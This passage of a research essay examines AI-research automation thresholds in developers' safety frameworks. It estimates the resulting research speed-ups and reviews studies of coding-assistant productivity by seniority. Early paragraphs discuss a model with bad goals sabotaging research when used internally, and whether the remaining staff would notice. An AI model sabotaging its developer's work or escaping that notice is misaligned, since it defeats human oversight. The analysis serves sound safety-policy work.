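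But OpenAI requires only security controls at High for self-improvement, even though that level comes early enough to catch sabotage. The reviewer wished that OpenAI also required safeguards against a model with bad goals when staff use the model internally, which would reduce sabotage. A model that also reached High in cybersecurity would need such safeguards anyway, but one with the same research ability and weaker cyber skills might not.

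The time between the levels may also be short. In December 2025 one of the AI Futures forecasters gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automating all coding to far surpassing the best humans at nearly everything in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. A superhuman research scientist would appear during that period, so the time between one level and the next would be even shorter. These are personal estimates, but they are a reason not to rely on one late threshold.

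The May 2026 critic proposed instead that OpenAI halt when an independent body decided that models had reached a time horizon of two months at a 50% success rate. The critic chose two months because a good researcher working without AI takes about that long to write a paper that a leading conference accepts, so the threshold still depends on a reference researcher. The critic admitted that two months was somewhat arbitrary, and somebody would first have to build test tasks that long. The advantage is that a person outside the company could check whether models had reached the threshold.

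### One missing skill

Anthropic and Google both use the word "fully" in their replacement thresholds, so one could object that a single weak skill might keep a model from ever meeting them. The underlying problem is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up most of a process helps little if one slow part remains. In the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one participant read the AI 2027 milestones this strictly, so that a superhuman coder would have to beat every research engineer at every purely engineering task, including its weakest.

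Another participant thought this went slightly too far, since a model could be worse than people at a few activities as long as it was not much worse. The AI Futures Project's later definitions allow that, because they depend on whether a project would go as fast without its coders. A model that writes code ten times as fast but makes more mistakes could pass if fixing the mistakes took less time than the faster coding saved. An assessor who goes through a list of the staff's duties and fails the model for falling short on one of them is applying a different and much harder test. Anthropic's current wording, "fully substitute for our entire set" of researchers, can be read either way.

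One argument for the strict reading is that if the work can't continue without people, they are still present and might notice that something is wrong. This holds only if supplying the missing skill requires them to look at the work. People who interpret surprising results read the company's results every day, but people who replace faulty chips don't. When a model lacks only one skill needed to reach the threshold, the developer should say which skill it is and whether the people who supply it would notice a problem.

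### Whose new hire, and in which year

Two companies that judge equally able models against their own entry-level researchers could reach opposite verdicts because one hires people who have already published research and the other hires new graduates.

For a threshold about acceleration, the company's own staff are still the right comparison, because progress there speeds up only if the model can do their work. For sabotage, the hiring standard is irrelevant, since the damage depends on the model's access. In either case, a developer could make the job title checkable by stating the person's degree, years of experience, and the longest task they would be given without supervision. Anthropic does something like this for the specialists in its weapons threshold.

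A harder problem is that the job changes while its title stays the same. Chan and colleagues expect that, as AI does more of the research, people will spend more of their time checking that AI systems designed and ran the experiments properly. Suppose a new hire in 2024 spent 30 hours of a 40-hour week writing and running code. By 2026 the same job might involve 5 hours of code and 25 hours of checking what agents have done. A model that could do the whole 2024 job might fail at the 2026 one, which consists largely of what models still do badly. With each release, models take over another part of the job, the staff keep the rest, and the models still fall short of the threshold.

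The standard can also fall. If researchers lose their hands-on skills, as Chan and colleagues fear, a model can match them more easily. The job used for comparison could even disappear. A professor told Field and colleagues that companies whose AI improves itself won't need as many researchers. A company that stops hiring junior researchers will eventually have none to compare the model with.

The standard remedy is to fix a baseline year. The AI Futures Project compares its automated coder with human coders who have no AI, and asks how the model would perform if someone dropped it into the "present day". Readers need to remember when the forecasters wrote that phrase. If someone applied it in 2028 to the staff of 2028, the baseline would again change over time. OpenAI avoids this ambiguity by naming 2024.

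Fixing the year suits thresholds about how much faster research has become. It suits a whole-staff threshold less well if the danger is that a company no longer needs people. A model that could have replaced the 2024 staff but can't replace today's staff in their current jobs hasn't removed the company's need for people. The developer should write down whether it means the staff of a fixed year or its current staff.

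An assessor needs a record of the job for whichever year they pick. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how their researchers divide their time, mainly to see whether humans still oversee the work. The same records would show what a junior, an engineer and a team leader did in a given year, so a later assessor would not have to reconstruct it.

### What researchers think of fixed lines

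Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about "red lines", which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

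Even supporters saw problems with verification and timing. Somebody would have to check that companies were obeying. A former researcher at a leading company said that drawing the line too early could handicap useful work, while drawing it too late would make it useless when people needed it.

A forecaster described the main problem in choosing a reference researcher, which is that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract risk that prompted it. A standard based on a job title, such as "can do our researchers' work", is vague and hard to measure but close to the danger, while "passes this set of coding tasks" is easy to measure but may have little to do with the danger. Another former company researcher compared a red line to a supervisor who is as dumb as possible and also the most trustworthy. A red line is trustworthy because everyone can see whether a company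 has crossed it. A standard based on a job title at a single company loses most of this benefit, because outsiders don't know what its researchers can do.

Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed to be interviewed, and ten of the 25 came through recommendations or the interviewers' own contacts, so the split is weak evidence of how common each view is. The interviews took place before the 2026 models appeared. The interviewers did not ask which level of researcher a red line should use.

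Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked about it. They and others suggested mandatory reports on how far AI had automated research and more outside visibility into the models that companies use internally. Many participants expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves, which would leave outsiders dependent on such reports. A developer could keep a threshold based on a reference researcher and also report, between assessments, how much of the work of a junior researcher, an engineer and a senior scientist its models already do.

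## Calculating how much research speeds up at each level

If a developer knew what share of its researchers' work a model could do, it could estimate how much the model would speed up its research. The arithmetic is short, but developers publish few of the inputs, so the numbers below are assumptions unless they come from a named source.

### When a model takes over part of the work

Let f be the share of all research time that goes to tasks a model can take over. Assume the model does those tasks instantly, at no cost and without supervision. Each piece of research then takes 1 − f of the time it used to, so by Amdahl's law researchers produce 1/(1 − f) times as much as before.

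If 30% of research time goes to work simple enough for an entry-level researcher, whoever does it now, automating that work raises the output of research labour to 1/0.7, or 1.43 times its old level. If work suited to a mid-career engineer takes up another 30%, automating both leaves 40% of the old time, and output rises to 2.5 times its old level. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) gets the same 1.4 times for commercial aviation by supposing that AI could address 30% of what holds the industry back.

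Under the formula, output rises slowly at first and steeply later. Going from 30% to 40% automation raises output by 17%, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it. If models improve steadily, a developer could pass the entry-level mark with little visible effect and then see large effects within a few model generations.

The real gain could be smaller than the formula gives. A model that does the entry-level work ten times as fast, rather than instantly, raises output to 1.37 times its original level. Checking the model's work also reduces the gain. Anthropic found that Claude produced so much code that human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Even if the model worked instantly, researchers who spent a third of the time they saved on checking would have only 20% of their time free, and output would rise to 1.25 times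 its original level.

The gain could also be larger, because Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing every task in the old proportions. If writing code takes no time, a researcher might test all five versions of an idea instead of spending a morning deciding which one to test. The share f also grows as models improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated research, assumes that the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks by a fixed percentage for every 1% improvement in AI technology. An estimate of f therefore applies to only one AI model.

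### Adding computers

Researchers also need computers to run their experiments, so a common model assumes that software progress (the rate at which better algorithms and training methods arrive) is proportional to L^a × C^(1 − a). Here L is research labour, C is the computing power available for experiments, and a is between 0 and 1. A higher a means that progress depends more on labour. If C stays fixed, multiplying L by k multiplies progress by k^a.

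If a is 0.5, automating entry-level work speeds up progress by a factor of 1.20 instead of 1.43, and automating mid-career work as well speeds it up by a factor of 1.58 instead of 2.5. Doubling the speed of progress then takes four times the labour, so the model must do 75% of the work. If a is 0.7, doubling it takes about 2.7 times the labour, and the model must do about 63% of the work.

Published estimates suggest that *a* is lower than either value. They assume that a company spends its money well, so that the last dollar buys as much progress from researchers as from computers. Each input's exponent then equals its share of spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guessed that computing took between 59% and 75% of research spending at leading developers, which leaves about a third for labour. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues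 (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a separate estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

These figures are rough. Whitfill co-wrote both works, and both depend on companies knowing how much progress each dollar buys. If a company misjudges this, its spending reflects only what it believed. Spending shares also describe small changes around a company's present mix of people and computers, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if labour grew tenfold.

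The table gives the speed-up in software progress for three values of a. The last row gives the share of work that a model must do to double progress.

| What the model does | Labour output | a = 1/3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entry-level work (f = 0.3) | 1.43 | 1.13 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| Acts as an assistant to every researcher, adding half a researcher's output | 1.50 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.33 |
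| All entry-level and mid-career work (f = 0.6) | 2.50 | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.90 |
| Everything except the hardest tenth (f = 0.9) | 10 | 2.15 | 3.16 | 5.01 |
| Share of work needed to double progress | – | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The assistant in the second row stands for OpenAI's High level for self-improvement. The figure of half a researcher's added output is a guess. With it, OpenAI's level speeds up progress almost as much as automating all entry-level work, even though a mid-career engineer is several years more senior than a new hire. Other guesses can change which speed-up is larger. With a = 0.5, an assistant who adds a quarter of a researcher's output speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.12, which is less than automating the entry-level work. An assistant who doubles each researcher's output speeds it up by a factor of 1.41.

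A developer can't rank thresholds by the seniority of the people they name. The speedup at a replacement threshold depends on how much of the company's work is at that person's level, and at an uplift threshold it depends on how much the person would help.

The table also assumes that the model runs on spare computers, but in practice AI agents use chips that could be running experiments. If agents take up a fifth of the computing power available for research and a is 0.5, the gain from automating entry-level work shrinks from 20% to 7%. If they take up 30%, the gain disappears. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much developers spend on running AI for their own research, but they cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

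### How far labour can stand in for computers

The formula L^a × C^(1 − a) assumes that the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, written σ, is 1. Economists use σ to measure how easily one input can replace another, and its value here is disputed. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for scarce computers, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, progress levels off however much labour the company adds, because experiments still need computers to run on.

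Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If the companies responded by using far more computing per researcher, that would suggest they could easily substitute one for the other. This approach gave a σ of 2.58, implying that researchers and computers are good substitutes.

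Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate with one change, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. This time σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour without extra experiments produces no additional progress.

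The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research computing equalled a third of its training computing every year, and they call this their coarsest input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs, which would make research computing nine times training computing instead of a third of it. The two figures may not count the same things. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but a ratio that changed over the years could.

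The main disagreement is over whether small experiments can replace large ones. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an online essay, says that the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years. It argues that if research required a narrow range of ratios between researchers and computing power, progress should have stalled during that growth, and it didn't. A commenter replied that the number of experiments near the largest scale never grew at that rate, and doubted that anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, released in 2019. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the commenter some support. It reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test.

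The next table shows how much this dispute matters at each level of automation, assuming that labour and computers contribute equally before automation begins and that computing power stays fixed.

| How easily labour replaces computers | Entry-level work automated | Entry-level and mid-career work automated | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2.58, from Whitfill and Wu's raw-computing version | 1.21 | 1.68 | No limit |
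| σ = 1, as in the formula above | 1.20 | 1.58 | No limit |
| σ = 0.83 | 1.19 | 1.55 | About 30 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.43 | 2 |
| σ = 0, close to Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiment version | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Except in the last row, the dispute barely changes the result for entry-level work, so at that level a developer could focus on estimating f and largely ignore σ. But for thresholds based on the best researchers or the whole staff, the result ranges from no speed-up to an unlimited one. The limit of about 30 comes from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which applies this formula to an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers.

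*Slow corporations* gives an estimate that does not depend on σ. It asks readers to imagine a company with the same total computing power as a leading developer, but with 800 median researchers instead of 4,000 varied ones and one week to work instead of a year. Its guess is that a normal company would make the same progress as the slow company in a tenth of a year or less. Anyone who agrees that slow, mediocre staff would hold research back this much should expect fast, excellent staff to speed it up by a similar factor. The essay's best guess is a 20-fold speed-up for a company with 200,000 AI researchers who are as good as the best human researchers and 50 times as fast.

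This argument rests on intuition, and it depends on returns not falling off at about the level of today's staff. The essay acknowledges this objection with the example of growing wheat, where taking away 99% of the water would ruin the harvest but adding a hundred times more would hardly improve it.

A strict shortage of computers would change which reference researcher a developer should choose. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that in this case there is no point running copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are only as good as the best human's, because the existing staff already have more good ideas than they can test. On this view, progress would speed up only with a model that has better ideas, such as the "superhuman" scientist in OpenAI's Critical level.

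### Software is only part of AI progress

Pace thresholds refer to overall AI progress, which also comes from training models on more computers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that half of recent progress came from more computing power and half from better software. On that assumption, a company that speeds up only its software work has to triple software progress to double overall progress (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2). If *a* is 0.5, this takes nine times the labour, and the model must do 89% of the work. If *a* is one third, it takes 27 times the labour, and the model must do 96%.

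This probably explains part of a dispute about Anthropic's estimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic as estimating that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times what it had observed. The post suggests instead that researchers working 40 times as fast would far more than double progress. If computers and software each contribute half, a 40-fold increase in labour output doubles overall progress when a is about 0.3, which is close to the estimates based on spending. When a is 0.5, the same increase speeds up progress about 3.7 times. The two sides could therefore accept the same formula and differ only about a.

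They may also mean different things by productivity. Redwood Research's objection applies to staff who work faster, and making existing staff faster helps more than hiring more of them. A larger staff duplicates work and has to wait for its own results. *Slow corporations* accounts for this by treating a 50-fold increase in staff above 4,000 as worth about as much as the fivefold increase from 800 to 4,000. A developer that uses a model as thousands of additional workers should expect a smaller speedup than the tables show.

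### Whether the gains build on themselves

The speed-ups so far are one-time increases. If a model makes research 1.5 times as fast, research might stay at that pace. In a runaway, each improvement speeds up the next one enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Ho and Whitfill describe this with one number, the return to research. If doubling all research inputs doubles software efficiency, the return is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, the return is 2. A return above 1 means that AI improving its own software could keep accelerating. When they measured research by counting published papers, their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, although the uncertainty was very large. Those estimates assume that AI labour can replace every input, including computers. When they instead assume that labour counts for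 only a third of research and computing stays fixed, they divide the estimates by three, and all of them fall below 1.

Whitfill and Wu reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They find that if σ is below 1, a runaway needs new ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. This effect would have to be strong enough that human researchers could have started the runaway without any AI help, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

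Cunningham and colleagues put a number on the feedback. They measure model ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines scores on many tests, and they start from three quantities:

- The return to research, which they put at about 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year.
- The gain in ability from better software, which is about 6.5 index points for every 2.7-fold increase in efficiency.
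- The extra research effort that one more index point makes possible, for which they had almost no direct evidence.

Acceleration sustains itself only if the product of the three is above 1, which requires each index point to raise research effort by about 15%. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI added nothing to research productivity at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had quadrupled it by Opus 4.8, based on a survey of Anthropic's staff. That is an increase of 9% per point, below the 15% required, and they think the survey figure is very likely too high.

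Even 9% is probably too high, because research effort grows more slowly than labour. If a is one third, a fourfold gain in labour produces a 1.6-fold gain in research effort, or about 3% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to be worth more for stronger models, so the newest models could be closer to the 15% line than the average over 16 points suggests. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

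None of the three quantities refers to a particular kind of researcher. Cunningham and colleagues treat the ability to replace human researchers at equal cost as separate from self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, a machine better than people at designing machines might not set off the intelligence explosion that the mathematician I. J. Good said in 1965 would unquestionably follow, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the machine's ability. A developer could therefore meet Anthropic's whole-staff test and see progress speed up once and then slow down.

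Conversely, research could accelerate while people still do some of the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking this possibility. The calculations above support this criticism for software progress, whose pace would double if a model did 75% to 88% of the work. Whether a developer would notice depends on whether it measures software progress separately from overall progress.

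AI might also help most with a limited set of problems. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples by gathering the low-hanging fruit. A model that can do only routine optimisation might speed up research until the easy gains run out. In that case, automating junior work would produce a one-time jump rather than the permanently higher rate shown in the tables.

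### When some researchers produce far more than others

Amdahl's law splits research into tasks and treats every hour of research as equally valuable. But an AI research threshold is defined by comparison with a human researcher, and a company's researchers probably differ greatly in how much they contribute.

One way to account for differences between researchers is to assume that their output follows a lognormal distribution, in which most people produce moderate amounts and a few produce very large ones. The spread, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm of output, is larger when researchers differ more. With a spread of 1, a researcher one standard deviation above the median on the log scale produces 2.7 times as much as the median researcher. At that spread, the top tenth of researchers produce about 39% of the total, and the bottom half produce about 16%.

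Suppose a model does the job exactly as well as the median researcher, and the company replaces each person below the median with one copy. Total labour output rises by only 14%, because the people replaced were producing little. If the model instead matches a researcher at the 90th percentile and replaces everyone below that level, output rises to about 2.4 times its original level. With a = 0.5, software progress becomes 1.07 times as fast in the first case and 1.53 times as fast in the second.

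Nobody knows the right spread for AI researchers, but the main result doesn't depend much on it.

| Spread | Share produced by top tenth | Share produced by bottom half | Output after raising everyone below the median to the median | Output after raising everyone below the 90th percentile to that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 31% | 1.13 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 39% | 16% | 1.14 | 2.36 |
| 1.5 | 59% | 7% | 1.10 | 2.58 |

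Matching the median researcher adds 10% to 14% to the speed of research in every row. If a model replaces people one for one, choosing the median researcher as the standard instead of a weaker one makes little difference to that speed, but choosing a researcher near the top makes a large one.

The strongest objection is that a company would not stop at one copy per person. If a company of 100 researchers with a spread of 1 keeps all of them and adds 100 copies of a median-quality model, labour output rises by 61%, compared with 14% from replacing the weaker half. Whether many average researchers can do what a few excellent ones do therefore matters as much as the spread. They probably can't if experiments are already waiting for computers.

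There is little published evidence on how unequal AI researchers are. *Slow corporations* argues that the best researchers matter more than the median, but this is its author's judgement. Whitfill and Wu treated all labour as equal in quality and listed this among their limitations. Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether software progress keeps coming from the same researchers, which would at least show how concentrated it is. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately. These numbers would help in estimating f but wouldn't show who produces what.

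The spread also affects thresholds that don't mention seniority. Clymer and colleagues compare losing a company's AI agents with laying off half of its researchers and engineers, but they don't specify which half. With a spread of 1, laying off the least productive half cuts labour output by 16%, so agents meet the threshold if they multiply output by 1.19. They have to double output if the layoffs are random, and multiply it by more than six if the company loses its most productive half.

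## Whether AI assistance helps novices or experts more

An uplift threshold covers a company's researchers as a group, but AI tools don't help all of them equally. If juniors gain most, average uplift can be large while the few people who produce most of the research barely speed up. The first studies of AI at work found that beginners gained most. Studies of newer coding tools have produced conflicting results about who gains, and almost none of them cover AI research.

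### Tools that make suggestions

The best-known early result comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, who studied 5,179 customer support agents and compared those who received an AI assistant early with those who received it later. *Experimenting with Generative AI* (2024) gives the average productivity gain as 14%. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, adds that newer and less skilled agents benefited most, while the most skilled gained little. The less skilled agents also began to write more like their skilled colleagues. The assistant probably passed on the habits of the best agents, who therefore had little to learn from it.

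*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, suggests that AI assistance can hold back the best staff. The AI improved conversations with customers but did not solve more of their problems, and it disrupted the work of the top performers.

Early studies of programmers had similar results. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a small web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, which then completed code as the developer typed, finished 55.8% faster. Differences in how much the tool helped each participant suggested that it could help people move into programming careers.

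Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed trials on developers' ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies designed and ran the trials, each giving Copilot to a random group of developers. Across 4,867 developers, those with access completed about 26% more tasks, though the uncertainty range is roughly 6% to 46%. MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the researchers works, reports that less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it.

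A study of public code over roughly the same years reached the opposite conclusion. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written Python code. They ran it on contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer's output at different levels of AI use. Their first version estimated that developers who let AI write 30% of their code made 2.4% more contributions. The version published in the journal *Science* in 2026 put the increase at 3.6%. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced programmers produced more, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

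One likely reason for this conflict is that the two studies covered different kinds of beginners. A junior developer at Microsoft has passed a hiring process, while a newcomer to GitHub may be a student learning to program. An entry-level researcher at an AI company is much more like the junior developer. The move to more independent AI agents can't explain the conflict, because both studies ended in 2024.

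### Felt speed and measured speed

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited sixteen developers with long experience of the projects they worked on. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Anthropic's models from early 2025.

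Tasks took 19% longer with AI (margin of error 2% to 39%), but the developers estimated afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster.

The slowdown was measured with tools that companies have since replaced, but the gap of about 40 percentage points between what developers believed and what was measured is still a reason to be cautious about surveys. If researchers misjudge their speed as badly as those developers did, they could report saving 30% of their time when they saved none.

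The developers' choice of tasks may also have affected the result. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they left important or daunting tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. They also left out large, open-ended work, where they thought AI might have helped more.

METR (2026) repeated its experiment from August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, which means they did 1.22 times as much work per hour. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, or did 1.04 times as much work per hour. Both margins of error include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

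METR calls these results only very weak evidence of how much AI now speeds developers up. More developers refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

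METR thinks the missing people and tasks were mostly those with the most to gain, so the true speed-up is probably larger. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated gains of 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer. Neither trial can show whether experts gain more than novices, because neither included any novices. The developers in the second trial had a median of ten years' experience.

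### Coding agents and seniority

According to *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), coding agents need less guidance than earlier assistants, work across many files, plan their own steps, and deliver finished changes instead of suggesting lines. The user's job becomes deciding what to ask for and judging the result. Senior people usually do both better than juniors, so one would expect agents to help them more.

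*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI's effect differed by rank at a mid-sized software company. It followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, during which staff moved from Cursor to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before they go in. The study compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and subtracted general trends, measured among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed.

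Individual contributors, the most junior rank, produced 27% more pull requests after they adopted AI. Senior engineers produced 42% more, staff engineers 39%, and principal engineers, the most senior rank below management, 38%. Managers gained the most, at 86%, but many had written little code before, so even a few extra pull requests were a large percentage increase.

Experts appear to gain more, but the differences among the engineering ranks could be chance. He and colleagues describe the gain as fairly uniform. Their sample included only 16 principal engineers, so it could easily miss a moderate difference. They also knew the ranks of only 386 of the 564 developers in their main estimate, mostly current employees, so the comparison largely leaves out former employees. The overall gain is uncertain too. Their simplest method gives an average of 42%, while two stricter ones give about 14%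 and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. They argue that the stricter methods understate an effect that grows with use.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a much clearer pattern in the other direction, with less active developers gaining proportionally more. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, and sorted the developers into four equal groups by how many commits, or saved sets of changes, they had made before. With interactive agents, which work alongside the developer, the least active group made 217% more commits and the most active group 62% more. Agents that work unattended added commits equal to 105% of the old total for the least active group and 7% for the most active. Autocomplete showed the same pattern in 2022, with gains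 of 85% and 21%.

But activity on GitHub is a poor guide to seniority. Someone who makes one public commit every two weeks could be a beginner, or a senior engineer who works mainly in a company's private code. Percentage gains also look larger for people who start from a low level. The least active users of interactive agents went from about 0.4 commits a week to 1.3, while the most active went from about 21 to 34, an absolute gain roughly 15 times as large.

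Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines delegating and checking most closely, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how expert the user seemed at the task. One instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Novices reached verified success, meaning success backed by evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions where something went wrong, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

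These are success rates with the tool, so they don't measure how much it helped. Experts would also succeed more often without it. The ratings of expertise and success may overlap too, because one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly could have made its user look like a novice.

Weaker evidence also suggests that AI helps experts more. IT Brew's *When senior coders ‘vibe’ more than their junior peers* (2026) reports that senior engineers at Insight Enterprises, a technology services company, thought AI saved them about 30% of their time, while juniors reported 12% to 15%. LeadDev's *AI doesn't create great developers, it amplifies them* (2026) describes research by the company GitClear, in which the people who got most from AI were already top performers. That could be because good developers adopt AI sooner. In a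 study by He and colleagues, early adopters produced far more than their coworkers even before they used AI.

| Source | Tools | What it measured | Less experienced or active | More experienced or active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete | Completed tasks | Larger gain | Smaller gain |
| Utrecht University | Any AI-written code, to 2024 | Contributions to public code | Almost no gain | Nearly all the gain |
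| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete | Commits | +85% | +21% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Interactive agents | Commits | +217% | +62% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Unattended agents | Agents' commits, relative to the old total | +105% | +7% |
| He and colleagues | Cursor and Claude Code | Pull requests | +27% | +38% to +42% |
| IT Brew | AI coding tools | Time saved, by self-report | 12% to 15% | About 30% |
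| Anthropic | Claude Code | Verified success, not gain | 15% of sessions | 28% to 33% of sessions |

People who don't understand the task get much less from an agent. Above a working level of competence, the differences are small or the studies disagree about their direction, so the claim that agents now favour experts is too simple. New hires at a leading AI company are already above that level in most of their work. The clearest gap is therefore at skill levels below that of any reference researcher a developer is likely to name.

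### Several kinds of experience

These studies also define experience differently. It can mean years in the profession, familiarity with a particular codebase, knowledge of the problem, or practice with AI tools, and a person may have some of these without the others. A scientist hired from a rival company might have fifteen years in the profession but no familiarity with the new employer's code.

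Familiarity with the code might explain the early slowdown METR found. The developers knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from help, and the projects were old and large enough for an AI to miss unwritten conventions. Results from He and colleagues fit the second part of that explanation. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% rise could be due to chance. He and colleagues add that the newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause.

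METR's later trial fits this pattern less neatly. The new recruits, some of whom had smaller and younger projects, seemed to gain less from AI than the returning developers. The returning group had only ten people, though, so the difference may be due to chance.

Understanding the problem can matter more than programming skill. Under Anthropic's definition, a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language is a beginner, while an accountant who has never programmed but can state exactly which rules a script must enforce is an expert. People in software jobs reached verified success in 34% of the sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

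The effect of practice with AI tools is hard to separate from the effect of better tools. In He and colleagues' data, developers' output was 1.5 times its old level three months after they adopted AI and 2 times after nine months. They think accumulated use explains much of this growth, though they couldn't separate it from the release of better models. Demirer and colleagues credit the models. The effect of Claude Code on its early adopters rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, while the effect of autocomplete in 2022, when its model barely changed, did not grow after the first weeks. If practice matters, an assessment in the first weeks after a release will understate what the model adds, especially for staff who are new to agents.

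### Time saved and value produced

Faster coding doesn't always lead to more finished work. For interactive agents, Demirer and colleagues measured 741% more lines of code, 109% more commits, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases (packaged versions ready for users). Some of the extra lines may only reflect wordier code. Across all three kinds of tool, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Four app stores together received more new apps, but people used new apps no more than before.

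Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort that follows, so the two are poor substitutes.

Much of that human effort comes from senior staff. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew 3.1 times and reviewers 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

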